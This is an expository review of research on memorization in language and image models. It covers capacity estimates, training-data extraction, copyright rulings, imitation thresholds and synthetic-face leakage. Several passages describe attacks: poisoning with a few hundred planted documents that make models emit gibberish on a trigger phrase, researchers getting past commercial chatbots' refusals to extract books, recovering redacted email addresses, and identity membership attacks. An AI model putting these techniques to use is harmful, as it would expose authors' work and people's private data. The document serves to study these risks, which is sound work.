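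### How much a model can hold

Another argument for the claim is that a model has too little room for everyone. To test it, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured that room in bits. They trained small models on random sequences of tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048. Someone without the model needs 11 bits to specify each token, because 2¹¹ is 2,048. If the trained model gives the correct token a probability of one half, that person needs only 1 more bit, and the model has supplied the other 10. Adding this up gives the total:

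*memorized bits = bits needed without the model − bits needed with it*

Random sequences have no grammar or facts to learn, so a model can only memorize them. As the team enlarged the dataset, the total amount memorized rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Storing the weights at double the precision raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters can hold 28.8 billion bits. If that capacity is spread evenly over 100 billion training tokens, a 100-token biography gets about 29 bits, and over 500 billion tokens it gets less than 6. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 trained on 15 trillion tokens, which leaves about 0.2 bits per biography. Recording one birth date from an 80-year period takes about 15 bits. Llama 3 therefore cannot have memorized everyone in its training data, even if it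 used all its capacity to do so.

Experiments on real text support this conclusion for the average passage. Morris and colleagues trained models on carefully deduplicated web text and separated memorization from general knowledge by subtracting what a reference model could predict. Once a dataset exceeded a model's capacity, the model began to replace details of individual texts with patterns that applied to many. With the largest datasets, the models completed passages from their training text no more often than passages they had never seen. By that measure, their correct completions came from general knowledge of language, not copying.

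But a model does not divide its capacity evenly. The same 28.8 billion bits could hold 1,000 bits about each of 28.8 million people and nothing about anyone else. In one of the team's text experiments, a model trained on more text than it had capacity to memorize most strongly memorized the texts with the rarest words. It reproduced the most unusual of them, a Japanese sentence in a mostly English dataset, in full from a single token. Of the twenty texts it had memorized most, seventeen contained languages other than English.

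These texts had no duplicates, but training made many passes over the small dataset, so the model did not memorize them from a single exposure. The result is still consistent with Feldman's argument about rare examples. Someone who writes in a language or on a subject that is rare in the corpus may take up far more than an average share of the model's capacity.

Other estimates of capacity are lower than 3.6 bits per parameter. In Nguyen and colleagues' experiments on random strings, models held about 0.5 to 1 bit per parameter. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) used Morris and colleagues' method on randomly assigned labels and found roughly 0.8 bits. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an earlier estimate of about 2 bits, from experiments by Allen-Zhu and Li on invented facts. In all these studies, capacity grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters. The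 lower estimates make it even clearer that a model cannot memorize everything, but even at those capacities it could memorize details about many individuals.

### Planted documents and the limits of dilution

An experiment on deliberate tampering seems to contradict dilution. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) planted documents in training text to make models produce gibberish in response to a particular phrase. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. A few hundred planted documents were enough in every case, although the largest models trained on more than twenty times as much ordinary text as the smallest. If dilution always worked, the largest corpora should have required more planted documents.

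This is partly because the models grew along with the corpora. The main experiments used about 20 tokens per parameter, so the models with the most ordinary text were also the largest, and larger models learn from fewer examples. Souly and colleagues suggest that model size may offset some of the dampening from the extra text. Hubble's comparison kept model size fixed, which is why dilution is visible there.

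Model size can't be the whole explanation, though. Souly and colleagues also trained their two smaller models on half and on double the usual amount of text, and the planted documents worked about equally well. This fourfold range in training text is close to the fivefold difference in Hubble.

The two experiments also measured different things. The planted documents all taught one simple response to a phrase that ordinary text did not contain, so later training was unlikely to change it. Recalling a biography is harder because a model has to connect one name with several details, while millions of other documents use similar names, towns and universities. A few hundred planted documents had an effect far above the threshold for success in every corpus, so a moderate weakening would have been hard to see. Hubble included passages with 1, 4 and 16 copies, where recall had more room to differ.

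When Souly and colleagues planted a different response and then continued training on ordinary text alone, its effect slowly weakened, much as recall of the early passages did in Hubble.

A larger corpus makes a model of a given size less likely to memorize a passage with a few copies, but a few hundred consistent documents can still change the model's behaviour even when they are a tiny fraction of its training text. How much this dilution protects people in commercial models depends on whether the training text grows faster than the model. Hubble's 8-billion-parameter models were trained on about 12 and 62 tokens per parameter, while Llama 3's model of the same size was trained on nearly 1,900. Dilution could be much stronger at that ratio for someone who appears once or twice, but Llama 3's corpus is also thirty times the size of Hubble's larger one, so it could contain more copies of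 the same person's details.

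## Recovering people's words from language models

Wei and colleagues knew which passages Hubble's models had memorized because they had planted those passages. With other models, researchers usually take a text that was certainly or very probably in the training data, give the model part of it, and check whether the model produces the rest. In 2021, Carlini and colleagues extracted hundreds of training passages word for word without access to a model's weights, and in 2023 Nasr and colleagues did the same to an early version of ChatGPT. Newer experiments measure how much of a particular book or person's data a model will reproduce, and the results range from nothing to almost everything.

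### The standard test

Researchers take 100 consecutive tokens of training text and give the model the first 50 (about 37 words), called the *prefix*. The model generates 50 more tokens, which the researchers compare with the real continuation, the *suffix*.

At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The simplest form of the test always takes the most probable token, a method called *greedy decoding*. The model then always produces the same continuation for a given prefix, and that continuation either matches the suffix or doesn't.

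Chatbots usually pick at random among the likelier tokens instead, so the same prompt can produce different answers. *Probabilistic extraction* measures the chance that one of those answers is the exact suffix:

*p = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀*

Here *p₁* is the probability of the first correct token given the prefix, *p₂* is the probability of the second given the prefix and the first token, and so on. Researchers can calculate these probabilities by running the real passage through the model once, without generating any text. A long match is improbable unless the model assigns a very high probability to nearly every correct token. Even if each correct token has a probability of 0.9, the chance of generating all 50 is only 0.5%.

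A greedy test can miss text that a model reproduces often. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) gives an example using a passage from *The Great Gatsby* and a 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's first Llama model. The model's greedy answer differed slightly from the novel, so the test recorded a failure. But the exact text had a probability of 14.3%, so the model would produce it about once in every seven attempts.

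Much smaller chances also matter if someone can keep trying. The chance of getting the suffix at least once in *n* independent queries is

*1 − (1 − p)ⁿ*

| Chance per query | At least once in 10 queries | In 100 queries | In 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14.3% | 79% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.5% | 5% | 39% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |

Many studies count a suffix as extracted if the model has at least a 0.1% chance of producing it per query. At that threshold, an attacker would need about 3,000 queries to be 95% sure of seeing the suffix. Without a copy of the original, the attacker would not know which of the 3,000 answers was the real one. But if a million users of a service entered the same prefix, about a thousand would receive the suffix.

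### Nearly exact copies

A test that requires an exact match also misses copies that differ by a comma. Cooper and colleagues therefore counted any continuation within five edits of the original, where an edit inserts, deletes or replaces one token. Checking every variant is impossible, since replacing two of the 50 tokens allows more than a trillion combinations. Their method keeps the 20 most probable partial continuations at each step, then adds up the probabilities of the finished ones that are close enough to the original. The total is a minimum because the search can miss some variants. For the *Gatsby* passage, including near-copies raised the chance of a copy from 14% to at least 72%.

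Greedy decoding from OLMo 2 32B, a model whose training data are public, exactly reproduced 0.61% of 10,000 Wikipedia passages. Counting less probable outputs and allowing small differences from the original text raised the share to 2.57%. The share stayed near zero for Wikipedia text written after the model's training.

Tests that count only exact copies miss more extractable text in larger models. In the largest Llama 2 model, 1,606 overlapping passages from *The Great Gatsby* counted as extractable only when the test allowed edits, compared with 76 in the smallest. For 1,289 of the 1,606, the model had no chance of producing the exact wording under the settings used. Often the only difference was something like a space after a dash, so a filter that blocks only exact copies would let such text through.

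### What counts as evidence

A model can produce a sentence from its training data without having memorized it. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, gives the example of a user who types out the first line of a Harry Potter novel and asks a chatbot to repeat it. The chatbot can copy the line from the request, whether or not it trained on the book.

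Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, propose a general check for this and other false alarms. They run the same test on suspected training passages and on *controls*, comparable passages that the model cannot have trained on. As with Hubble's zero-copy passages, any success on the controls comes from something other than memorization. For each suspected passage, the team calculates

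*p-value = (1 + number of controls that score at least as high) / (1 + number of controls)*

Suppose 4 out of 999 controls score at least as high as the suspected passage. The p-value is then 5/1,000, or 0.5%. If the researchers had decided in advance to accept false alarms for up to 1% of unseen passages, they could claim that the model had memorized this one. A passage that fails the test may still have been memorized.

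The check showed that short matches can be misleading. The team tested OLMo 2 32B on 5,000 Wikipedia passages from before the end of the model's training and 5,000 controls from afterwards. When the model had to produce 10 tokens, it completed 7.54% of the training passages, but the false-alarm rate estimated from the controls was 1.84%, so guessing could account for about a quarter of the apparent extractions. With 50 tokens, it completed 0.74% of the training passages, against a false-alarm rate of 0.04%. Even that rate came from a single control whose text turned out to have been in the training data.

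Prompts can also supply the answer in ways that are hard to notice. One published method searches for a short prompt that makes a model output a chosen sentence. It worked on Llama 2 with a famous quotation from the hockey player Wayne Gretzky, but it worked equally well with a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, long after the model's training ended. Its success with the Gretzky quotation therefore does not show that Llama 2 had memorized it.

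Both problems affect the main result of *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, the paper that Cooper criticises. It reports that commercial models given further training on novels reproduced up to 85–90% of a book when prompted to write passages from other books. This figure counts any match of five consecutive words. Each prompt contained a detailed summary about half as long as the passage, and each model wrote 100 versions of every passage. The paper did not test the procedure on books the models had not seen, which would have shown how many five-word matches occur by chance. Cooper accepts that the models did copy some passages of hundreds of words, and that further training can bring out text a model memorized earlier. The experiment is therefore good evidence that copying occurred, but not that the models reproduced nearly entire books.

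Other researchers have argued that extraction is poor evidence of memorization in general. Liu and colleagues found in 2025 that language models can complete text word for word even when that text was not in their training data. Morris and colleagues likewise found that models trained on their largest datasets completed seen and unseen passages equally often. *Extractable Memorization from First Principles* disputes the conclusion on two grounds. First, text that researchers believe a model has never seen may have near-copies in the training data. Second, a test that fails to separate seen from unseen text does not discredit a different test that does.

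The second argument is convincing for long and distinctive passages, because the controls directly measure how often a model succeeds without having seen the text. Liu and colleagues' finding still matters to contributors because, if near-copies explain it, deleting one copy of someone's text may not stop the model from completing the text.

### Memorized text that nobody can extract

With good controls, researchers can detect memorization far too weak to produce a copy in practice. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues compared the probabilities that Llama 3.1 70B gave to books in its training data with those it gave to later books by the same authors. They removed quotations of older works from the later book, then counted a passage as memorized if its probability was higher than that of any passage that remained. One later book repeatedly quotes Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven", which the model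 had almost certainly seen.

By this measure, the model had memorized 68.5% of Dan Brown's *The Da Vinci Code*. But only 12.3% of the novel was in passages that someone could be 95% sure of obtaining word for word within 100,000 queries, or 18.7% if small differences were allowed. The weakest memorized passages had a probability of about 10⁻²¹ of being generated in a given query. At a thousand queries per second, generating one of them would probably take several times the age of the universe.

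Someone who could only sample the model's output therefore couldn't recover most of what it had memorized from this novel, though someone with the weights could still find signs of it. The threshold depends on a single comparison book for each author, so it is less certain than a false-alarm rate based on thousands of passages. Even when the threshold was raised by a factor of 100,000, 55.6% of the novel remained above it.

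### Why an average says little about one author

*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of individual books. It used 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 titles that Meta and others used for training, to test 14 models whose weights anyone can download. The team tested 100-token passages starting every ten characters through each book. They calculated how much of the book lay in passage endings that a model had at least a 0.1% chance of reproducing when given the beginning of the passage.

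With random passages from Books3, Llama 3.1 70B had an average extraction rate of about 0.6%. The results for individual books were very different:

| Book | Share extractable from Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|
| George Orwell, *1984* | effectively all |
| J. K. Rowling, *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 96% |
| Paulo Coelho, *The Alchemist* | 49% |
| Toni Morrison, *Beloved* | about 12.5% |
| Richard Kadrey, *Sandman Slim* | less than 0.4% |

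Less than 2% of most of the tested books was extractable, but the share was far higher for a minority. An average of 0.6% doesn't show this variation. The same average could result if the model memorized a few sentences from every book or, if the books were all equally long, if it memorized 1,200 of them completely and none of the rest. An author who knows only the average cannot tell whether their book is in the majority or the minority.

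The model had memorized Rowling's novel so thoroughly that it regenerated nearly the whole book from part of the first sentence. The program fed the model's output back to it as the next prompt, adding no other text from the book except standard chapter headings. The result scored 0.992 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, and most of the differences were in formatting and spelling.

The number of copies probably explains much of the variation. The seven largest models all memorized the same two parts of *Beloved*, which contain famous quotations that the team found all over the internet. Popular books also tend to appear in more than one pirated collection and on many web pages. This explanation fits Hubble's finding that popularity made little difference when the number of copies was equal.

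The study found that memorization varied even between books by the same author, such as the journalist Ta-Nehisi Coates, so authors can't infer much about the memorization of one book from that of another. It also varied between models of similar size. Llama 3.1 70B could reproduce 49% of *The Alchemist*, while comparable models from DeepSeek and Alibaba could reproduce about 4% and 6%.

Newer Llama models usually memorized more of a given book than older ones of similar size. With a stricter threshold of 1% per query, the extractable share of Rowling's novel rose from 25% in the largest Llama 1 model to 91% in Llama 3.1 70B. Meta trained the newer model on far more text, but this dilution did not protect the book. The study did not establish why, but extra copies or repeated training on the same books could have outweighed the dilution.

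A low extraction score can also result from a weak test. When the team gave Llama 3.1 70B 800 tokens of *Beloved* at a time instead of 50, the share of the book they could extract rose from about 12.5% to nearly 80%. Attackers who knew most of a Hubble biography had a similar advantage. Longer prefixes made little difference for other books, and the team could not extract books the model hadn't seen in training, however much text they supplied.

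### Books from commercial chatbots

Companies train their chatbots to refuse requests for long copyrighted passages, and some also filter the output. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested these safeguards on four commercial models in August and September 2025. They gave each model the opening of a book, asked it to continue, and kept asking for more. Two complied immediately, but the team first had to get around refusals from the other two. They counted only nearly exact passages of at least 100 words that appeared in the same order as in the book.

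The best results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* were:

| Model | Share of the book recovered | Cost of the continuation requests |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | $1.37 |

These figures can't be used to rank the models by safety, because the team used different settings for each. They also show the worst cases rather than typical ones. The team chose most of the books because Llama 3.1 70B had memorized them heavily, and even so, most runs recovered no more than 10% of a book. None of the models continued *The Duchess War*, a less famous novel that is also in Books3. As expected, none continued a novel published after their training.

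A small percentage of a book can be a lot of text. The 4% from GPT-4.1 was about 3,200 words, and the longest single passage from Gemini was 9,070 words. In 2023, the longest passage that Nasr and colleagues obtained from ChatGPT was just over 4,000 characters.

Safeguards can also hide memorization without removing it. GPT-4.1 stopped at the end of the first chapter, but it produced more text when the team started from later chapters and repeated requests it had refused. Ahmed and colleagues told the four companies about their findings in September 2025, and three months later the procedure still worked on some systems. All four models are now old, and newer safeguards may perform better or worse.

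### Private details and text with gaps

Famous novels are a poor guide to the risk for someone whose emails are in a training set. To study this risk, researchers often use the public emails of staff at Enron, an American energy company that collapsed in 2001. Two recent experiments used them to test *diffusion language models*. Most chatbots write from left to right, but these models start with blanks and fill them in over several rounds, using the text on both sides.

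In *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models*, Luo, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a diffusion model and a left-to-right model of the same size on the same text, then trained both once on the Enron emails. They prompted each model with the 100 tokens before an email address and counted the address as extractable if the model had at least an even chance of producing it within 10,000 queries. Out of 3,000 addresses, 213 were extractable from the left-to-right model and 16 from the diffusion model.

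The diffusion model produced the 16 addresses when it filled in one token at a time. When it filled all the blanks in a single step, none of the addresses were extractable. Each correct token gives the model more context for the next, so a slower setting that improves output quality can also make training data easier to extract.

The test gave the diffusion model only the text before the address, although such a model can also use the text after it. In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling*, Wang and Asokan (2026) trained the diffusion model LLaDA-8B on 10,000 Enron messages for five passes and tested it both ways. It recovered 16.3% of the email addresses when given only the preceding text, and 40.5% when given the text on both sides. Before training on the emails, it recovered only 1.4% with text on both sides, so most of the addresses it recovered after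 training were not guesses.

A left-to-right model of similar size, Llama 2 7B, recovered 35.9% of the addresses from the preceding text. It can also use the text that follows indirectly. When it proposed 16 candidates and the researchers chose the one that best fitted the rest of the message, it recovered about 50%. Whether a diffusion model is safer than a left-to-right one therefore depends on what the attacker already has.

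Wang and Asokan's experiment exposes a weakness in redaction. Suppose someone trains a model on a company's emails, and a court later releases those emails with the addresses blacked out. The remaining text is then an ideal prompt for recovering the addresses. Recovery rates would probably be much lower for emails that appear once among trillions of tokens, since the researchers used a small dataset and repeated it five times.

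Conversations with chatbots can leak in a similar way. After training LLaDA-8B on 10,000 pairs of user requests and answers, Wang and Asokan gave it the answers and asked it to fill in the requests. It reproduced 3.4% of the requests exactly. Someone who saw only a published answer might recover the private request that prompted it, if the developer had trained on both.

### An author's style and characters

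Extraction tests count copied words, so they can't detect a model that writes like an author without copying. When Ahmed and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 on George R. R. Martin's *A Game of Thrones*, it scored exactly 0%. Yet it wrote a scene in which Ser Waymar, one of Martin's characters, faces the Others in a snowy forest and dies, as he does in the novel. The team noticed plots, themes and characters from the original books in the uncopied text of all four models they tested, but did not measure how often they appeared.

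Such a scene is closer to imitation than to reproduction, and it doesn't prove that the model trained on the novel itself, because reviews, plot summaries and fan fiction contain the same names and events. It also doesn't show that the model can imitate Martin's prose, since a model could know the plot without being able to write like him. The prompts in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* asked for each author's style and voice, but the main score counted only matching words. A test of style would have to compare the output with other work by the same author and with similar work by different authors, so that features common to the genre were not mistaken for the author's own style.

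### Whether a model contains a copy

In November 2025, two European courts reached opposite conclusions on whether a model itself can be a copy of its training data. In *GEMA v OpenAI*, the Munich Regional Court held that song lyrics memorized in the model were infringing copies, as were the lyrics ChatGPT had reproduced in response to simple prompts. In *Getty Images v Stability AI*, the High Court in London held that Stable Diffusion, an image generator, was not itself an infringing copy of Getty's photographs. The cases involved different models, kinds of work and national laws, so neither ruling refutes the other. The Munich ruling was under appeal in January 2026, according to Ahmed and colleagues.

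The distinction matters because a model that contains a copy could infringe copyright even if it never outputs the work. Every download of the weights would then create another copy. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues point out that a court could also order such a model destroyed, as courts have done with pirated DVDs.

Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, write that American courts have yet to decide whether a model can contain a copy of a work it trained on, although they have generally rejected the broader claim that a model is an infringing version of everything it trained on. Lemley, a law professor, previously represented AI companies in some of these cases. Lemley and Cooper expect courts to find that a model contains a copy of a work only if extracting it is straightforward. Under that test, Llama 3.1 70B could contain a copy of *Harry Potter and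 the Sorcerer's Stone* but not of *Sandman Slim*, although Meta trained it on both. *The Da Vinci Code* would be a harder case, because the model has memorized most of the novel but readily reproduces only a small part of it.

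## Recognisable faces and artistic styles in image generators

An image generator can show a film star in a scene that nobody photographed, or paint a harbour in Monet's style without copying any of his harbours. Programs that recognise faces and artistic styles can measure how closely a new picture resembles one person's face or one artist's work. Researchers have used these programs to estimate how many pictures of someone a model needs to imitate that person, and to check whether the faces it supposedly invents belong to real people.

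### The imitation threshold

Text-to-image models train on pictures paired with captions, which lets them connect a name with a face or a style. In *How Many Images Does It Take?*, Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2025) estimated the *imitation threshold*, the smallest number of training images of a person or style that a model needs to imitate them recognisably when given the name.

The direct way to find how many pictures a model needs to imitate someone would be to train the same model repeatedly with different numbers of pictures of one person. The team estimated that even an efficient search would cost about $10 million, so they compared many people within existing models instead. They chose 400 celebrities, 400 politicians, 400 classical artists and 400 modern artists, some with no pictures in the training data and others with tens or hundreds of thousands.

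The researchers first counted how many training images showed each person or their work. Only about 60% of the images whose captions mentioned someone did so, so the team also compared the embedding of each image with those of up to ten reference pictures. They then had each model produce 1,000 pictures per name and measured the cosine similarity between these and the most similar training images. Finally, they ordered the names from fewest training images to most and used a standard statistical method to find where the similarity first jumped.

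| Model | Image-caption pairs in training data | Celebrities | Politicians | Classical artists | Modern artists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LDM | 400 million | 626 | 449 | 416 | 412 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.1 | 2.3 billion | 399 | 284 | 304 | 208 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 2.3 billion | 371 | 302 | 302 | 212 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 5.85 billion | 617 | 385 | 330 | 292 |

Verma and colleagues summarise the range of thresholds as 200 to 700 images. Human judgments mostly agreed with their estimates. When fifteen people rated pictures of 40 celebrities, their judgments matched the threshold's prediction 82.5% of the time. For art, the agreement was 95%, but only one expert rated the 20 styles.

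Estimating a threshold from a finished model requires three assumptions. The first is that people with equal numbers of pictures are interchangeable, so that a singer with 300 pictures shows what would happen to an actor with 300. The second is that nothing else, such as pictures of similar-looking people, affects both the number of pictures and the similarity. The third is that every picture of a person contributes equally to what the model learns about them.

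The assumption that every picture contributes equally is doubtful. The training data contained 706 pictures of the American singer Cacee Cobb, well above the threshold, yet Stable Diffusion 1.1 produced poor likenesses of her. Only six of those pictures showed her alone, and group photographs make it harder to connect a name with the right face. Among people with fewer than 1,000 images, politicians had about twice as many pictures of themselves alone as celebrities did, which may be why politicians have lower thresholds in all four models.

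The team also checked the method by training a model on people and styles it had not seen before. In one test, the model needed about 250 images of each, close to the method's estimate of 234. This supports the approximate size of the threshold, but the threshold describes a group, such as celebrities, rather than any particular member. The score is also an average over 1,000 generated pictures, so a person could fall below the threshold even if a few pictures were good likenesses.

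Counting a person's pictures under only one name can understate how well a model can imitate them. The actress Thandiwe Newton had only 172 pictures under that name, but Stable Diffusion 1.1 imitated her far better than it did other people with similar counts. Another 12,177 pictures carried the earlier spelling of her name, Thandie. Verma and colleagues suggest that the threshold could help settle copyright and privacy claims, but anyone using it that way would need to find every name under which a person's pictures appear.

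### A count of pictures, not of contributors

The threshold is a number of pictures of one person, and it does not depend on how many other people are in the training data. In the table, the threshold for celebrities was nearly the same for Stable Diffusion 2.1 as for LDM, though Stable Diffusion 2.1's dataset was almost fifteen times as large. If other people's pictures diluted that person's in proportion, the threshold would have risen by the same factor. As a share of the dataset, the threshold was 1 picture in about 640,000 for LDM, 1 in 6.2 million for Stable Diffusion 1.5, and 1 in 9.5 million for Stable Diffusion 2.1.

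This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of dataset size, because the models differ in other ways. Verma and colleagues suspect that Stable Diffusion 2.1 has higher thresholds than 1.5 because it uses a different component to interpret prompts. But the result resembles Souly and colleagues' finding that a few hundred planted documents can change a language model's behaviour regardless of how much text it was trained on.

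A threshold of several hundred pictures would still protect most private individuals from imitation by name. Even Mary Lee Pfeiffer, the mother of the actor Tom Cruise, had only 14 pictures in the training dataset for Stable Diffusion 1.1. Newer generators may need fewer pictures to imitate someone, as larger language models need fewer copies of a passage to memorize it. All four models in the study date from 2022 or earlier. The method also works only when researchers can search the training data, which many developers of newer models do not disclose.

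The threshold also applies only to a model as its developer released it. Users can train the model further on pictures they choose, and *StyleGuard* (2025), a paper on protecting artists from this practice, reports that as few as 20 works are often enough to imitate an artist's style. One common tool, DreamBooth, ties the style to a word that the user can put in prompts. An illustrator with 50 pictures in the original training data may therefore be safe from imitation by the standard model, but not by someone who downloads 20 of those pictures and trains the model further on them. As with voice cloning, this can happen even if the original developer never used the illustrator's work.

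### Faces of people who supposedly do not exist

A generated likeness of a real person is more troubling when nobody asked for it. A popular website called This Person Does Not Exist shows artificial faces made by a *generative adversarial network*, or GAN, in which two neural networks train against each other. A generator turns random numbers into pictures, and a discriminator learns to tell those pictures from real photographs. The generator never receives the photographs, but the discriminator's feedback can still carry information about the people in them.

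Webster, Rabin and colleagues (2021), in *This Person (Probably) Exists. Identity Membership Attacks Against GAN Generated Faces*, tried to work out from a GAN's output whose photographs had trained it. They trained GANs on photographs of known people, then trained a face recogniser on different photographs of 8,631 candidates, including the people in the GAN's training data. They generated about 17,000 faces, twice the number of candidates, and used the recogniser to assign each face to the candidate it most resembled. If the faces were spread evenly, each candidate would be matched about twice. The stricter version of the test flagged anyone matched more than 20 times as likely to be in the training data.

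This is an *identity membership attack*. It uses resemblance to detect membership, and it needs only other photographs of the same people, not the ones the developer used. The table gives the results for StyleGAN, a well-known GAN, when each person supplied about 360 photographs.

| People in the training data | Flagged people who were in the data | Expected from guessing | People in the data whom the test flagged |
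|---|---|---|---|
| 111 | 69.5% | 1.3% | 36.9% |
| 220 | 75.5% | 2.6% | 16.8% |
| 440 | 42.9% | 5.1% | 2.7% |
| 880 | 14.3% | 10.2% | 0.3% |

Here, adding people did protect those already in the data. With 880 people, the test flagged 21 candidates and three of them were correct, which is little better than guessing. Because the number of photographs per person stayed the same, this is some of the best evidence for the popular claim that training on many contributors erases individual identity.

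The protection depended on everyone supplying a similar number of photographs. In a second experiment, the team trained StyleGAN on 2,000 people with 20 photographs each and 80 people with 300 each. The test found 18 of the 80. More than half of the candidates it flagged were from that group, compared with less than 1% by guessing.

A person's share of the photographs fits the results of both experiments better than the number of people does. Each of the 80 supplied about 0.47% of the photographs, almost the same as each person in the group of 220, and the test found a similar proportion of both groups. In the group of 880, each person supplied only 0.11%. This makes sense for randomly generated faces, because a generator that matches the make-up of its training data will more often produce faces like those that make up more of the data. Users of a text-to-image model can instead request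 a person by name, which may be why the imitation threshold depends so little on a person's share.

The result for 880 people does not prove that they were safe. The recogniser identified the right person in only 86% of real photographs, and Webster and colleagues expected a better one to make the attack more accurate. They also found that training StyleGAN beyond about 17,000 steps made the attack more accurate without improving picture quality on the standard measure.

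### When a match is only a lookalike

Generated faces can be used to train face recognisers without collecting photographs of real people. They don't serve this purpose if they show people from the generator's training data. Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel (2024), in *Unveiling Synthetic Faces*, looked for such cases in six synthetic face datasets. They compared the embedding of every synthetic face with that of every photograph used to train the generator, and counted two images as a match if their similarity exceeded a threshold.

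Engineers choose that threshold by testing pairs of photographs of different people and accepting a small proportion of false matches, here 1 in 10,000. Such a threshold suits a border gate that compares one traveller with one passport. But CASIA-WebFace, a collection of web photographs that trained several of the generators, contains about 494,000 images. At the same error rate, comparing one synthetic face with all of them would produce

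*494,000 × 0.0001 ≈ 49 false matches*

Nearly every face would then match someone, even if the generator had never used the collection. The actual number of matches depends on how the recogniser behaves on those photographs, but a closest match among hundreds of thousands is weak evidence on its own.

Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel found that almost every synthetic face had a match, but warned against treating this as proof. They therefore inspected the 1,500 most similar pairs for each dataset by eye. They set aside images without faces, pairs that did not convince a human observer, and pictures of children, whom both recognisers and people find hard to tell apart. Convincing pairs remained in all six datasets, and several observers agreed unanimously on the examples the researchers published. One dataset, DCFace, contained obvious matches even though its makers had removed faces that were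 too similar to the training photographs.

Some of the synthetic pictures were slightly altered versions of a training photograph, which is hard to explain by chance. Others appeared to show a person from the training photographs in a different pose or light. These are weaker evidence, because comparing DCFace with CASIA-WebFace involves almost 250 billion pairs, and some pairs of strangers will look very alike. The researchers concluded that they could not reliably estimate the rate of leakage from similarity scores.

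Borsukiewicz, Boutros and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Similarity Is Leakage*, showed how misleading the usual thresholds can be. They compared nine synthetic datasets with four collections of real photographs. In two of the collections, all or nearly all the synthetic faces matched someone, whether or not the generator had used that collection. The team calls these false alarms *phantom leakage*. Collections taken from the web often include the same celebrities, so some of the matches may have been genuine, but this is unlikely to explain nearly all of them.

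The results also depended on the recogniser. When the team compared the synthetic dataset HyperFace with CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, one recogniser matched 0.3% of the synthetic faces and another matched 97.4%. A study that used only one of them could have reported almost no leakage or almost complete leakage, depending on which it used.

Borsukiewicz and colleagues propose comparing synthetic faces with real lookalikes instead. For each real photograph, they found the most similar photograph of a different person in the same collection. Both people exist, so their resemblance is natural. Synthetic faces are suspicious as a group only if they tend to be closer to the real photographs than these lookalikes are to each other. The team expresses this as a score called *Scaled Overlap*:

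*SO = 100 × the probability that a synthetic face's closest match is more similar than a real face's closest lookalike*

A score of 50 means that synthetic faces are as similar to real people as real people are to their closest lookalikes, and higher scores indicate leakage. If a synthetic face is closer to its match than 90% of real faces are to their lookalikes, it contributes 90 to the average. The team averaged the similarities from five recognisers to reduce the effect of any one recogniser's mistakes.

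They calculated the score for single images and for whole identities. Synthetic datasets contain many pictures of each invented person, so the team averaged the embeddings of those pictures and compared the result with similar averages for real people.

| Synthetic dataset | Real collection used to make it | Score for single images | Score for identities |
|---|---|---|---|
| CemiFace | WebFace4M | 53.7 | 93.3 |
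| SFace2 | CASIA-WebFace | 29.7 | 68.5 |
| IDNet | CASIA-WebFace | 26.1 | 57.1 |
| DCFace | CASIA-WebFace | 20.4 | 43.4 |
| IDiff-Face | FFHQ | 21.3 | 38.8 |
| HyperFace | CelebA | 0.2 | 0.0 |

The identity score exceeded 50 for three datasets, each time against a collection used to make the dataset. Against unrelated collections, the highest score was 47.6, so the new measure did not repeat the false alarms. The identity scores are mostly higher than the image scores because averaging removes differences in pose and lighting and leaves the features that an invented person's pictures share. The average may therefore closely match a real person even when none of the individual pictures resembles anyone in particular.

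CemiFace has the highest score partly because, as the team found, five of its 55 images of each invented person were copies of real photographs. Without those five, the identity score fell only to about 89 (the paper prints it as 0.89), so the generated pictures also resembled real people. This is probably because CemiFace's makers steered the generator with identity information derived from real faces. The resemblance is closer to imitation than to accident, because the generator received a description of a real face and produced pictures that fit it.

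These results substantially weaken the claim that synthetic faces generally expose real people, but they do not refute the examples that Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel found by eye. Scaled Overlap is an average over a whole dataset, so if 1,000 of DCFace's 550,000 images were perfect copies of training photographs, its image score would rise by less than 0.2 points. Borsukiewicz and colleagues accept that inspecting the most similar pairs is still the most reliable way to find individual cases.

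They also checked whether each synthetic face resembled one person in particular. The ten real photographs closest to a synthetic face usually showed six to eight different people, and in most datasets a single person dominated the list for fewer than 5% of faces. They take this as a sign that most synthetic faces draw on several people. A completely new face would also have several different neighbours, so the result does not show whose features went into a synthetic face, but it suggests that close likenesses of one person are uncommon.

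### Moving generated faces away from real ones

The simplest remedy is to delete synthetic faces that resemble training photographs too closely. The makers of the Vec2Face dataset reported discarding the 0.4% of generated samples that overlapped with real people. *Beyond Real Faces* (2025), an earlier survey by several of the Scaled Overlap researchers, reports that another study still found leakage in Vec2Face. Deletion depends on a face recogniser and a similarity threshold, so it can miss real matches and remove harmless lookalikes.

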